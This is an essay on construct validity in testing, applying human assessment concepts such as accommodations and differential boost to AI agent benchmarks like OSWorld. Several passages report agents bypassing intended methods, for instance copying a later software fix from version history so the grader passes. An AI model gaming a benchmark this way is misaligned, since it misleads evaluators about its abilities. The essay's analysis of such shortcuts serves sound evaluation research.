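# When tests built around human inputs stop measuring what they should in AI agents

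## What a test is meant to show and what its procedure assumes

A test is a fixed procedure for finding out something about whoever takes it. In school exams, personality questionnaires, brake tests for cars and the benchmarks that rank AI systems, someone sets tasks and conditions, records what happens, and draws a conclusion that goes beyond those results. Most of these procedures were designed for a person to carry out, but AI systems now take many of the same tests. An AI system may be unable to see the page or press the pedal, or it may be able to get round the task in a way no human could. The score can then stop supporting the usual conclusion. Psychologists and educational researchers have worked on the human version of this problem since the 1950s, mostly under the name of validity.

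Suppose a blind candidate for an office job takes a written arithmetic test. The candidate gets the same printed sheet and the same hour as everyone else, hands the sheet back empty, and scores zero. The *construct*, meaning the property the testers want to measure, is skill at arithmetic. The procedure is the printed sheet, the pencil and the hour. The score is the zero, and the conclusion is whatever somebody believes or does because of it, such as deciding that the candidate cannot add or should not work in the accounts office. Zero is the correct mark for an empty sheet, and the test may work well for sighted candidates. The error is in drawing the conclusion from the score, because the procedure requires sight, which is not part of the skill being tested.

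*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, such as eyesight on an arithmetic test, and it weakens construct validity. *Construct underrepresentation* is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct, as when an arithmetic test has forty additions and no division. A test can have both problems, and Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that every test does to some extent.

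### How validity moved from the test to the conclusion

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), then set out the idea at length. Test makers had previously checked a test against an outside measure, such as later grades, or argued that its questions were a fair sample of some subject. Neither method is enough for a property like anxiety, which has no agreed outside measure and no agreed body of content to sample.

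Their worked example is an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what it measures. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X could just as well measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that scores on X correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These findings favor the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one.

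Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". In their example of an anxiety test, X, all the evidence for what the test measures comes from people, including how much students' palms sweat and how tense their fraternity brothers rate them. A language model could fill in X and get a score, but this evidence would not help interpret that score.

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, turned this into a general theory. He argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, so the same test can support a sound conclusion about one candidate and an unsound one about another. He also pointed out that what counts as irrelevant depends on the conclusion. Heavy reading demands distort a test of subject knowledge, but they are relevant if the tester only wants to predict performance in a job that needs both reading and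 subject knowledge.

Messick's theory requires many kinds of evidence, so a tester with a limited budget needs to know where to begin. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) suggested writing out the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from score to decision (the interpretive argument), then collecting evidence on its most doubtful links (the validity argument). For the arithmetic paper, the chain might be that the mark reflects what the candidate can do with these sums, that these sums represent arithmetic in general, and that arithmetic in general is what the accounts office needs. The blind candidate breaks the first link, which assumes that candidates can see the sheet. Few testers would have thought to write that assumption down. Kane's approach is probably the most practical idea in the literature for anyone who wants to use a human test on a machine,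 since most of the problems come from assumptions like this one.

The 2014 edition of the testing profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* made fairness a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* says this gave test developers more of the responsibility for fairness, whereas the 1999 edition had left test users to decide largely for themselves whether a test was fair for their purposes. Fairness in the 2014 edition includes access, meaning that test takers should have an "unobstructed opportunity to demonstrate their standing" on whatever the test measures (quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025, *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*).

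In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity", used this broadly, now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether anyone should act on it. The objection makes no difference to the arithmetic paper, where the zero already fails as a measure. It matters more when a score measures the right thing but the decision is still in doubt. For example, a regulator might trust a figure for a vehicle's stopping distance and still refuse to license the vehicle.

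AI testing has mostly not reached these disputes. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none, and that nearly half were published with no argument or evidence for construct validity. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) puts the share with no definition at about 22%. Nobody can say which score differences on those benchmarks are irrelevant, because nobody has defined what the benchmarks are meant to measure.

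### How an AI agent takes a test

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, observing results as it goes. It is built around a model, usually a language model, which on its own only turns an input into an output. The *harness* is the software that passes observations, tools and memory to the model and carries out its actions. Usage varies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model a "scaffold", and use "evaluation harness" for the separate machinery that runs and grades the test.

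In a test where the agent has to book a flight, the harness sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. When the model outputs a request to search for flights, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the stored context, which is the text the model will receive at the next step. This loop may repeat a few times or thousands of times, until the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Scoring may then use an exact match with a stored answer, a program that checks the result, or another language model as judge. The AI developer Anthropic uses the same example in its engineering guidance to separate what an agent reports from what it has done. The agent may end with the message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

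When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness's designers have to choose between compressing the earlier record and starting afresh with a handover note. In Anthropic's own testing, compression alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks, and the engineers came to treat fresh starts as essential. Human exams involve no such choice, because nobody else decides what a candidate will remember of earlier questions.

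Such choices affect scores considerably. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold, the software around the model, on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. Accuracy shifted by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

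*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that tested three models with four scaffolds and scored each run by the final state of a database. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. The experiment ran each combination on only 15 tasks, with one attempt per task, so the exact order is not very reliable, but the size of the changes between scaffolds fits Starace's result.

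A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, as Anthropic also notes in its guidance. As with Messick's reading demands, whether this is a problem depends on the conclusion being drawn. A company about to buy an agent wants to know how the model and harness perform together, because it is buying both. But if someone wants to compare two underlying models, or to know the most a model could do for a malicious user, a poor harness adds construct-irrelevant variance.

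### What human procedures take for granted

A tester who designs for people makes assumptions about input, response format, time, memory and working conditions. The tester assumes that test takers can perceive the material, such as print or a moving picture, and can answer in the form the marker expects, such as a tick, a mouse click or a foot on a pedal. The tester also assumes that everyone can do roughly the same amount of work in an hour, which is no longer true when one taker reads a thousand pages in that time and another spends most of it waiting for a web page to load. Test takers are expected to remember the start of the session at the end, but not to know the whole textbook word for word. They are also expected to work alone, in a room the invigilator controls, without the answer key.

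Rodriguez and Thurlow distinguish access skills, which a candidate needs to take a test at all, from target skills, which the test is meant to measure. Most of the assumptions above concern access skills. An AI agent can fall short of these assumptions or far exceed them, sometimes both in the same test.

### Too low, too high, or about something else

A barrier unrelated to the skill being tested makes the score too low. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty, and his example was a knowledge test that required so much reading that poor readers lost marks. For language models, the barrier can be as small as a currency format. Truong and colleagues describe an item in GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics questions, where a correct answer was marked wrong because the model wrote "$7.00" instead of "$7".

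Some low scores of this kind come from plain mistakes in the test rather than from a human assumption, so it helps to rule those out first. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, and found faults in 25: nine contradicted the airline policy that the agents had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. These figures imply that the agents averaged below 2% on the faulty tasks. Some of the rise reflects how the researchers searched, because they started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, though they also checked each task by hand.

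A bypass makes the score too high. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness, and one of his examples is a sight-reading exam in which the candidate happens to know the piece. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that were supposed to repair software but instead found a later version of the code in the project's version history. The repair works and passes the grader, so the score counts as evidence of a skill that the agent may not have used.

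Some people reply that finding a quicker way is also an ability. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, so what matters is whether the agent would still succeed if its surroundings changed slightly. That seems right for an agent that copies a later repair from the version history, since a new fault in live software has no such repair to copy. It is less obviously right for an agent that looks up a formula any working engineer would also look up. The tester has to decide which resources are part of the construct before seeing who uses them.

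The third error is a change in meaning, where the score looks plausible but reflects some other property. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may well give a reading. Its main example is the personality questionnaire. Such questionnaires pair statements like "I am talkative" with reversed ones like "I am quiet", and the scorer flips the reversed answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for the first statement and, after flipping, 2 for the second, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 depending on the trait, so the model appears to have an ordinary personality when its score reflects only a habit of answering 4.

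This error is harder to catch than the other two. A barrier tends to leave error messages or rejected answers in the log, and a bypass leaves an odd route to the solution, but a mid-range personality score looks normal. Shared vocabulary makes the problem worse, because people can treat two different things as one when both go by the same word. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account of a workshop on AI measurement, uses the psychologists' term for this, the jingle fallacy. "Reasoning" was among the workshop's examples.

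### Why equal conditions do not settle it

The traditional safeguard in testing is to treat everyone alike. The Conversation's *Standardised tests limit students with disability* describes the assumption behind national school tests such as Australia's NAPLAN, that giving everyone the same content under the same conditions is fair. But a blind candidate given the same printed sheet as everyone else can't read it. Rodriguez and Thurlow attribute the problem to the interaction between features of the test and features of the taker, so nobody can find it by inspecting the sheet alone. Similarly, a leaderboard that runs every model through one harness can still favour whichever model happens to suit that harness.

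Changing the conditions doesn't guarantee a valid test either, because the change may be a bad one. In the National Federation of the Blind's *What's the Score?*, a mother in Utah recalls her blind daughter, then in fourth grade, coming home from a multiple-choice test suspecting that the right answer had not been among the choices. When the mother and other parents looked into the state's testing, the problems they found included a lack of proofreading for tests transcribed into braille. Even an error-free transcription doesn't help a blind candidate who never learned to read braille.

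A change can also go too far and alter what the test measures. Reading the questions aloud is an accommodation on an arithmetic test because it removes a barrier, but on a reading test it does the candidate's work. Likewise, a tester might give an agent a written description of a computer screen instead of the image. This is harmless if the construct is skill with spreadsheets, but not if it includes finding the right button on a crowded screen, because the description does that part of the task for the agent. Comparing the two sets of instructions will not always show whether a change has altered the construct. The tester also needs to check the scores for measurement invariance, which means that takers with the same level of skill get the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to.

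## Listing the assumptions a test makes about its taker

A tester can find an assumption like "the candidate can see the sheet" before anyone takes the test, by going through the procedure one feature at a time. The audit has four steps:

1. Write down the claim that the score has to support.
2. List every feature of the procedure, including those that seem too obvious to mention.
3. Mark each feature as a target skill, an access skill or an administrative convenience.
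4. For each feature, write what would happen to the score if an agent lacked what the feature requires, or got round it.

The claim has to come first because, as Messick pointed out, it decides what counts as irrelevant.

This order follows evidence-centred design, an approach to building tests that Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed at the Educational Testing Service. The designer starts with a claim about the taker, works out what behaviour would count as evidence for it, and only then writes tasks that bring out that behaviour. For the arithmetic paper, the claim is that the candidate can add, the evidence is correct answers to unfamiliar sums, and the task is the printed sheet, although the sums don't have to be printed to provide that evidence. Anyone auditing an existing test has to work backwards from the task, because often nobody has written down the claim.

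The labels "target" and "access" come from school testing. In *Knowing What All Students Know* (2005), Ketterlin-Geller describes how she and her colleagues built a computer-based mathematics test for third-graders. They first used the state's standards to define the construct as calculation, algebraic relations, statistics, geometry and measurement. Written questions also require reading, which was not part of the construct, so each child first took short reading tests. Children who had trouble recognising words then got simpler wording, and children with poor comprehension could click an icon to hear the question. Children also took a five-item test of using the mouse, and those who struggled with it got more practice or help.

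An agent tester can copy the mouse test almost directly by asking the agent to click a labelled button on an otherwise empty page. If the agent can't do this, its failure to edit a spreadsheet is weak evidence that it lacks spreadsheet skills.

Rodriguez and Thurlow credit the full scheme of access skills, target skills and adaptations to later work by Ketterlin-Geller and by Kettler and colleagues. They add that the target skills can be unclear, and that an auditor can accept the test developer's definition of them or question it.

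Administrative conveniences are features that make a test cheaper or easier to run. Ketterlin-Geller's test chose each question based on the child's earlier answers, which was efficient but stopped children from going back to change an answer. A convenience like this can be a hidden access requirement, so it belongs on the list too.

### The audit applied to OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, such as duplicating two slides in a presentation. The agent gets a written instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. It controls the mouse and keyboard with short pieces of code, and a program then checks the final state of the machine. When the benchmark came out, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. Many evaluations leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, leaving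 361.

An OSWorld score could be used to claim at least two things, including that an agent can complete office tasks and that it can operate a graphical interface, meaning the windows, menus and buttons that a person clicks. Xie and colleagues described the tasks broadly, as open-ended computer work, but attributed the models' low scores mainly to trouble locating things on the screen and not knowing how to use the software. People have since interpreted the scores in both ways.

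Seeing the screen and moving the mouse are access skills under the office claim but target skills under the interface claim. An auditor could most easily overlook the virtual computer's terminal, a window where the user types commands instead of clicking.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% an agent can substitute terminal commands and Python scripts for much of the graphical work. One analyst inspected every task to make these judgments, and a second judged a random sample. The published percentages are based on how often the two agreed.

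Some of the terminal-only tasks are meant to be done in the terminal, such as one where the user asks for help force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. In others the intended method is less clear. For example, an agent can install an extension in the code editor VS Code by clicking through menus or by typing one command. The substitution group includes many spreadsheet tasks, such as filling every blank cell in a range with the value above it. A person would do this inside the spreadsheet program. An agent has to find out which file is open, but can then do the rest with a script.

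This bypass is harmless under the office claim, because the user gets the same spreadsheet either way, but under the interface claim it makes the score too high. Someone who relied on that score to use the agent on an old booking system that has no files to edit or commands to type could find that it does much worse than expected.

Epoch AI's percentages describe what the tasks allow. It did not count how often models took the shorter route, but it did see some models download packages for editing spreadsheets even though their harness gave them no tool for running code. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on a task about collecting contact details into a table. So withholding a code tool does not confine an agent to the graphical interface, since the agent can open a terminal and type commands.

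The percentages still limit what a score can mean. An agent that wrote good scripts but could do little with a mouse might, in principle, score around 45%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in July 2025, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), so that score alone could not establish much skill with graphical interfaces. Higher scores are more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026, and even if it completed every task in both of Epoch AI's groups, roughly 38 points must have come from other tasks. A few of those points could come from the 8% or so of tasks that are impossible by design, which the agent passes by saying they can't be done.

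Two other features of OSWorld show up in the audit, and one is its use of live websites, which saved the designers from building their own. Some of these sites blocked the agents as robots or showed them CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. Using live sites therefore assumes that they will admit the test taker, which has nothing to do with either claim.

The test also assumes that its taker can interpret the wording of the instructions. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, and Epoch AI's two analysts disagreed about whether this was clear enough to attempt. Guessing what a user means is arguably part of office work, so it could be a target skill if the test claims to measure office work. If the test claims to measure interface use, guessing is an access skill, and a wrong guess makes the score too low.

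### Which OSWorld

Epoch AI analysed a version from OSWorld's main repository after the July 2025 update, known as OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, worked through about 300 reported problems for that update. It mostly changed the scoring programs rather than the tasks. In some cases it added limits to the instructions, such as "using only built-in features", which make the method part of what the task is meant to measure.

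The lab also found valid solutions it had not foreseen. Annotators had marked a task about customising the background in VS Code as impossible because the built-in options were not enough, but they had not thought of installing an extension. This was also an assumption about the taker, and it penalised resourceful agents. Epoch AI found that the lab had changed about another 10% of the instructions since the update, so an OSWorld score without a version is hard to compare with other scores.

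*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a separate benchmark with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. It replaces many live sites with 31 that the researchers host themselves, and each release is frozen so that the tasks behind a published score don't change. Yuan and colleagues describe operating the graphical interface as "the central object of evaluation", and contrast their benchmark with Agents' Last Exam, which treats the interface as one tool among several.

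The test procedure did not enforce the claim chosen in the paper. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its action budget on code, file operations and direct calls to software, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between those and the graphical interface. Across the two models' 216 runs, Yuan and colleagues found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks.

One of the tasks has both a barrier and a bypass. The agent has to book a hotel on a site where a pop-up keeps moving. It sees only still screenshots, so by the time it clicks, the close button has moved. A person would hardly notice the problem. The researchers also use this task as an example of an agent bypassing the page, by using browser commands to extract the site's internal data. When they analyze such difficulties, Yuan and colleagues label a run "untested" if the agent never reached the difficulty or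 took a shortcut past it. That seems the right way to record a bypass under the interface claim, because the run is not evidence for or against the skill. The headline score has no such category, and a shortcut that produces the right final state still earns full credit.

Bypasses can also cause errors. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. The error counts against the agent under the office claim too, provided the check on the result is thorough enough to detect it.

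Harness developers can widen the gap further. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that lets agents on OSWorld 2.0 use terminal commands as well as the mouse and keyboard, while the main official baselines typically get only the mouse and keyboard. Ranking the two together is reasonable for claims about finished work but misleading for claims about interfaces.

### Performance and competence

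Cognitive scientists have long distinguished a system's *competence*, what it can do, from its *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have mostly neglected the distinction. He gives an example from child psychology. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expected things to fall, and may have dropped their toys because of poor motor control.

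Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a different task suited to it. He and Zhou tried the second with images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image classifier confidently labelled as objects such as a crossword puzzle. The classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. A similar experiment could show people only occasional screenshots of the moving pop-up. If they also missed the button, the screenshots would explain much of the agent's failure.

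Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, name two mistakes that correspond closely to the last step of the audit. The first, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the competence being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. One of their examples comes from Hu and Frank, who tested whether language models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than checking which sentence it assigned a higher probability. Answering questions about grammar takes an extra skill that the test was not meant to measure.

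The second mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a successful method because people don't work that way. Millière and Rathkopf think the question should be whether the method is general. A model can add if it has a general procedure for addition, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. By that standard, a script that fills in blank spreadsheet cells is a real solution to the office task, even though few office workers would write one. Downloading the finished file from OSWorld's public dataset would not be, though Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done it.

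### Whether any failure can be excused

One objection is that this makes tests impossible to fail, because defenders of an agent that does badly can always find some access skill to blame. A dispute of this kind arose over analogies between strings of letters. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at them. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Both sides had already seen the scores, so it is hard to know whether either would have classified counting the same way before seeing them.

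The best reply is to fix the target before seeing any results. Millière and Rathkopf's own standard makes this practical. For a demand to count as auxiliary, it has to lower performance and it has to be conceptually independent of the construct. A tester can settle the second condition on paper, by deciding whether counting belongs to analogical reasoning or whether using a mouse belongs to office work. The first condition needs an experiment, which can go against the agent. If the tester removes the supposed barrier and the score stays where it was, the excuse has failed. (Whether the change also helps takers who never faced the barrier is a further check, known as differential boost.)

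Some failures remain even after researchers correct the obvious unfairness in a test. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be to blame, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives a similar case for the image-recognition networks of 2018, which did no better than chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. Blurry vision and restricted labels could not explain the result, since people did better when choosing from the same two answers.

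Fixing the target in advance is in tension with Millière and Rathkopf's expectation that researchers will keep revising their ideas of what the competences are as they learn how models work. The two are compatible if revisions apply to the next round of testing and old scores stay under the old definition. Excusing a failure only means that the tester can't infer from it that the agent lacks the ability. A company whose agent can't close the pop-up still has no hotel booking, even if the agent might have made one with a better view of the screen.

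People's failures should be examined in the same way. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the possibility that researchers dismiss human mistakes as slips but treat a model's mistakes as evidence against its competence. The human testers on the original OSWorld were college students who failed about 28% of the tasks, and few readers would conclude that they couldn't use a computer. Epoch AI assumes that unclear instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks all contributed. An auditor who accepts those explanations for students has to check whether they also apply to agents.

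### An audit table

The table gives part of the audit for OSWorld. For another test, replace the claims and the features and keep the last two columns.

| Feature of the procedure | Claim: "can complete office tasks" | Claim: "can operate a graphical interface" | If the agent lacks what it requires | If the agent bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the screen | Access skill | Target skill | Office score too low; interface score correctly low | Reads files directly: harmless for office claim, interface score too high |
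| Using mouse and menus | Access skill | Target skill | Office score too low; interface score correctly low | Writes a script: harmless for office claim, interface score too high |
| Interpreting a vague instruction | Target skill | Access skill | Office score correctly low; interface score too low | Asks the user: decide beforehand whether to allow it |
| Live websites | Convenience | Convenience | Site blocks the agent: both scores too low | Finds the data elsewhere: harmless for office claim if correct, interface skill untested |
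| Reference answers in a public dataset | Convenience | Convenience | No effect | Downloads the answer: both scores too high |

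## Deciding whether a changed input still gives the same test

An audit identifies features of a test that might get in an agent's way. Removing one of them may leave the test essentially as it was or produce a different test. In school testing, an *accommodation* is a change to the procedure that removes a barrier and leaves the construct unchanged, while a *modification* alters the construct, so the score means something else. The definition of accommodation in the 2014 *Standards*, which Rodriguez and Thurlow quote, adds that accommodated scores should be comparable enough to pool with everyone else's.

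Reading aloud is an accommodation on an arithmetic test but a modification on a reading test. The difference is clearest for a child who struggles to decode print, which means turning written letters into words. If an adult reads out a problem about packing 36 eggs into boxes of six, the child still has to see that it calls for division and then do it. But in a decoding test, the child has to look at the printed word "cough" and say it, so an adult who reads it out has given the answer.

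Changes to comprehension tests are harder to classify. In *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, a review for the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, Sireci (2004) concluded that reading a passage aloud probably turns a reading comprehension test into a listening comprehension test, and recommended keeping the two sets of scores apart. In one study he cites, the same two-factor statistical model fitted the scores from both versions. This is only weak evidence that they measure the same thing, since a listening test could easily have the same structure as a reading test. Classifying the change requires first deciding whether "comprehension" includes decoding.

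Lovett (2025), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, points out that people often don't know whether a change has kept scores comparable. He therefore calls all changes accommodations and treats comparability as a question to investigate. For agents, it is probably safer to keep "accommodation" and "modification" as separate terms, and to use neither until there is some evidence about whether scores are comparable.

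### Phillips's five questions

In 1994 S. E. Phillips, writing about high-stakes tests, proposed five questions to ask before departing from standard conditions. In Lovett's updated version they are roughly these:

1. Will the change alter the test's statistical properties, such as its reliability or the way individual questions behave?
2. Will it compromise measurement of the target skills?
3. Would it also raise the scores of students without disabilities?
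4. Could students with disabilities adapt to the standard conditions?
5. Is the process for deciding who gets the change itself reliable and valid?

Lovett applies these questions to a candidate who wants extra time on a certification test for a health care profession. Reviewers look for research comparing standard and extended versions of the test, and ask content experts and users of the scores whether speed is part of the skill. They also look at how much the extra time helps people with and without disabilities, whether the candidate's records show a need or only a preference, and how the organisation checks such records. Whether speed is part of the skill can settle the matter on its own. If the job involves working out doses in an emergency, speed is a target skill and extra time is a modification.

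The fifth question is easy to neglect. Lovett cites *New York Times* figures from 2019 in which 5.8% of students in the top 1% of schools by income had an official accommodation plan, compared with 1.5% in the bottom 1%. Similarly, a developer with many engineers could build a custom harness for a benchmark and argue that it only removes barriers, while a small team runs the default. A tester who accepts that argument from one developer should offer the same harness to the others.

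### Comparing the gains of two groups

Phillips's third question led to the *interaction hypothesis*, which holds that a sound accommodation raises the scores of takers who face the barrier and does nothing for the rest. The reasoning is that fluent readers lose no marks to the print, so they have none to win back when somebody reads it aloud. *Differential boost* is a weaker requirement: both groups may gain, but the group facing the barrier has to gain more. (Usage varies, and Rodriguez and Thurlow attach the two names the other way round.)

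Suppose 200 children take a mathematics test marked out of 100. Half of them decode badly and half read fluently. Within each half, 50 children take the test as printed and 50 hear an adult read the questions aloud. Here are two possible outcomes, both invented:

| Outcome | Poor decoders | Fluent readers | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 70 (gain of 30) | 72 to 75 (gain of 3) | 27 |
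| B | 40 to 70 (gain of 30) | 72 to 95 (gain of 23) | 7 |

Outcome A is what a tester would expect if difficulty reading the questions had lowered the poor decoders' scores. In outcome B, the fluent readers gain 23 points even though they could already read the questions. Perhaps the adult explained the questions while reading them aloud, so the children no longer had to work out which operation to use, which is part of the target skill. The poor decoders' scores are the same in both outcomes, so a tester who tested only them could not tell A from B.

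Outcome B still counts as a differential boost, since 30 is more than 23. So the tester has to look at the comparison group's own gain as well as the difference.

A difference in gains can also arise by chance. If the scores in each group of 50 have a standard deviation of 20, each average has a standard error of 20/√50, or about 2.8 points. The difference in gains combines four such averages, which doubles the standard error to about 5.7. A difference of 27 is nearly five standard errors from zero, but a difference of 7 is little more than one and could easily be luck.

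### What happened in schools

Sireci, Li and Scarpati found more than 150 papers on test accommodations. Only 38 analysed data on how a change affected scores, and 21 of those assigned students to conditions at random. They reported this in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, an earlier version of their 2005 review.

The strict interaction hypothesis did not hold up well. The reviewers concluded that students with and without disabilities generally both gained, but that students with disabilities gained more, so they proposed the weaker version instead. Their table is more mixed. Of its 14 entries for experiments on students with disabilities, six support the hypothesis, two partly support it and six do not. In four of the six that do not, the change did not help students with disabilities either.

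Researchers have studied extra time more closely than any other change in experiments of this kind. Sireci and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Chiu and Pearson that pooled 20 studies of various changes. On average, students with disabilities gained 0.16 of a standard deviation and other students gained 0.06. For extra time alone, the gains were 0.37 and 0.30. The extra-time result looks more like outcome B than outcome A, because both groups made sizeable gains and the difference between them was small. Zuriff re-examined five experiments and found a similar pattern. Students with learning disabilities did better with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons, and other students did better in half of them.

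The evidence on reading aloud is more favourable in mathematics than in other subjects. In a review by Tindal and Fuchs, reading aloud seemed to help students with disabilities on mathematics tests without helping other students, as did braille and large print. Across all subjects, about half the studies that Sireci and colleagues reviewed found a benefit, and others found either no gain or similar gains in both groups. The reviewers suspect that some of these studies gave the help to a large group when only a few students needed it.

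A Texas experiment with a more narrowly defined group fits that explanation. Third-graders took the state's reading test either as usual or in two sessions in which someone read the proper nouns and question stems aloud. These changes raised the odds of passing sevenfold for children with poor decoding but did not help average decoders.

Later reviews have not produced a simpler rule. Rodriguez and Thurlow summarise several reviews from 2012 to 2020. These generally report that accommodations affect the scores of people with disabilities, and that the size of the effect depends on the subject, the accommodation and how schools carry it out.

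### When the difference in gains misleads

The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) gives an example where the interaction hypothesis holds perfectly but the change is still a bad one. Children take a spelling test by writing down words they hear, and a week later they take another in which they may ask for a dictionary. Suppose the children still learning English improve and the native speakers don't. Whatever the pattern of gains, looking up a word doesn't show that a child can spell it. The native speakers may have been reluctant to ask for the dictionary, or may already have been close to full marks.

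Ceilings like this are common. A comparison group that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, however much easier the change makes the target skill. In an experiment by Runyan, 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without took a reading test. She recorded their scores after the standard 20 minutes and again when they had finished. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly. But anyone who had finished within 20 minutes could not gain, so the result may support the hypothesis less than it seems to.

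The comparison group can also do worse. Abedi and colleagues gave 946 eighth-graders mathematics questions under several conditions, and simpler English narrowed the gap between students with limited English and the other students. Sireci and colleagues point out that the gap narrowed because the other students scored lower on that version than under any other condition. Reporting only the difference in gains would hide that drop.

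A good accommodation can also fail the test. If only a third of the barrier group actually faces the barrier, and those children gain 30 points, the group's average rises by only 10. Teachers' judgement may not be enough to identify those children, since Helwig and Tindal found that teachers could not accurately tell which students would benefit from hearing a test read aloud.

Some barriers affect everyone. For example, a time limit set only to fit an exam into a morning may lower every score, and relaxing it then helps all test takers, perhaps equally. Sireci and colleagues interpret the results on extra time partly in this way, and suggest that many school tests are unintentionally speeded, meaning that the time limit affects the scores. Relaxing the limit for everyone then makes more sense than arguing about who deserves more time. Lovett similarly advises that if everyone gains, testers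 should go back to the second question or consider making the change part of the standard test.

### Checking scores against later performance

Gains alone can't show whether a changed test still measures the same thing, so the National Research Council wants evidence from outside the test. If accommodated and standard scores mean the same thing, they should relate to another measure of the skill in the same way. Most school tests lack a good outside measure, but for admissions tests, the grades students later get are an obvious candidate.

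In the 1980s, researchers followed candidates with disabilities who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or the GRE, its graduate counterpart. Scores earned with accommodations were mostly comparable to standard ones, except when candidates had extra time. These candidates typically had up to 12 hours for an SAT that others took in about three. Those who reported learning disabilities later got lower college grades than their SAT scores predicted, and the shortfall was larger for those with more time. Their high school grades did not overpredict their college grades in this way, so the most likely explanation is that the time limits were too generous and inflated the scores.

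Results from the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, are harder to interpret. The Law School Admission Council's *Accommodated Test-Taker Trends and Performance for the June 2012 Through February 2017 LSAT Administrations* reports that candidates with extra time had higher average scores than candidates without accommodations in 18 of 20 sittings. That doesn't establish that the extra time inflated their scores, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

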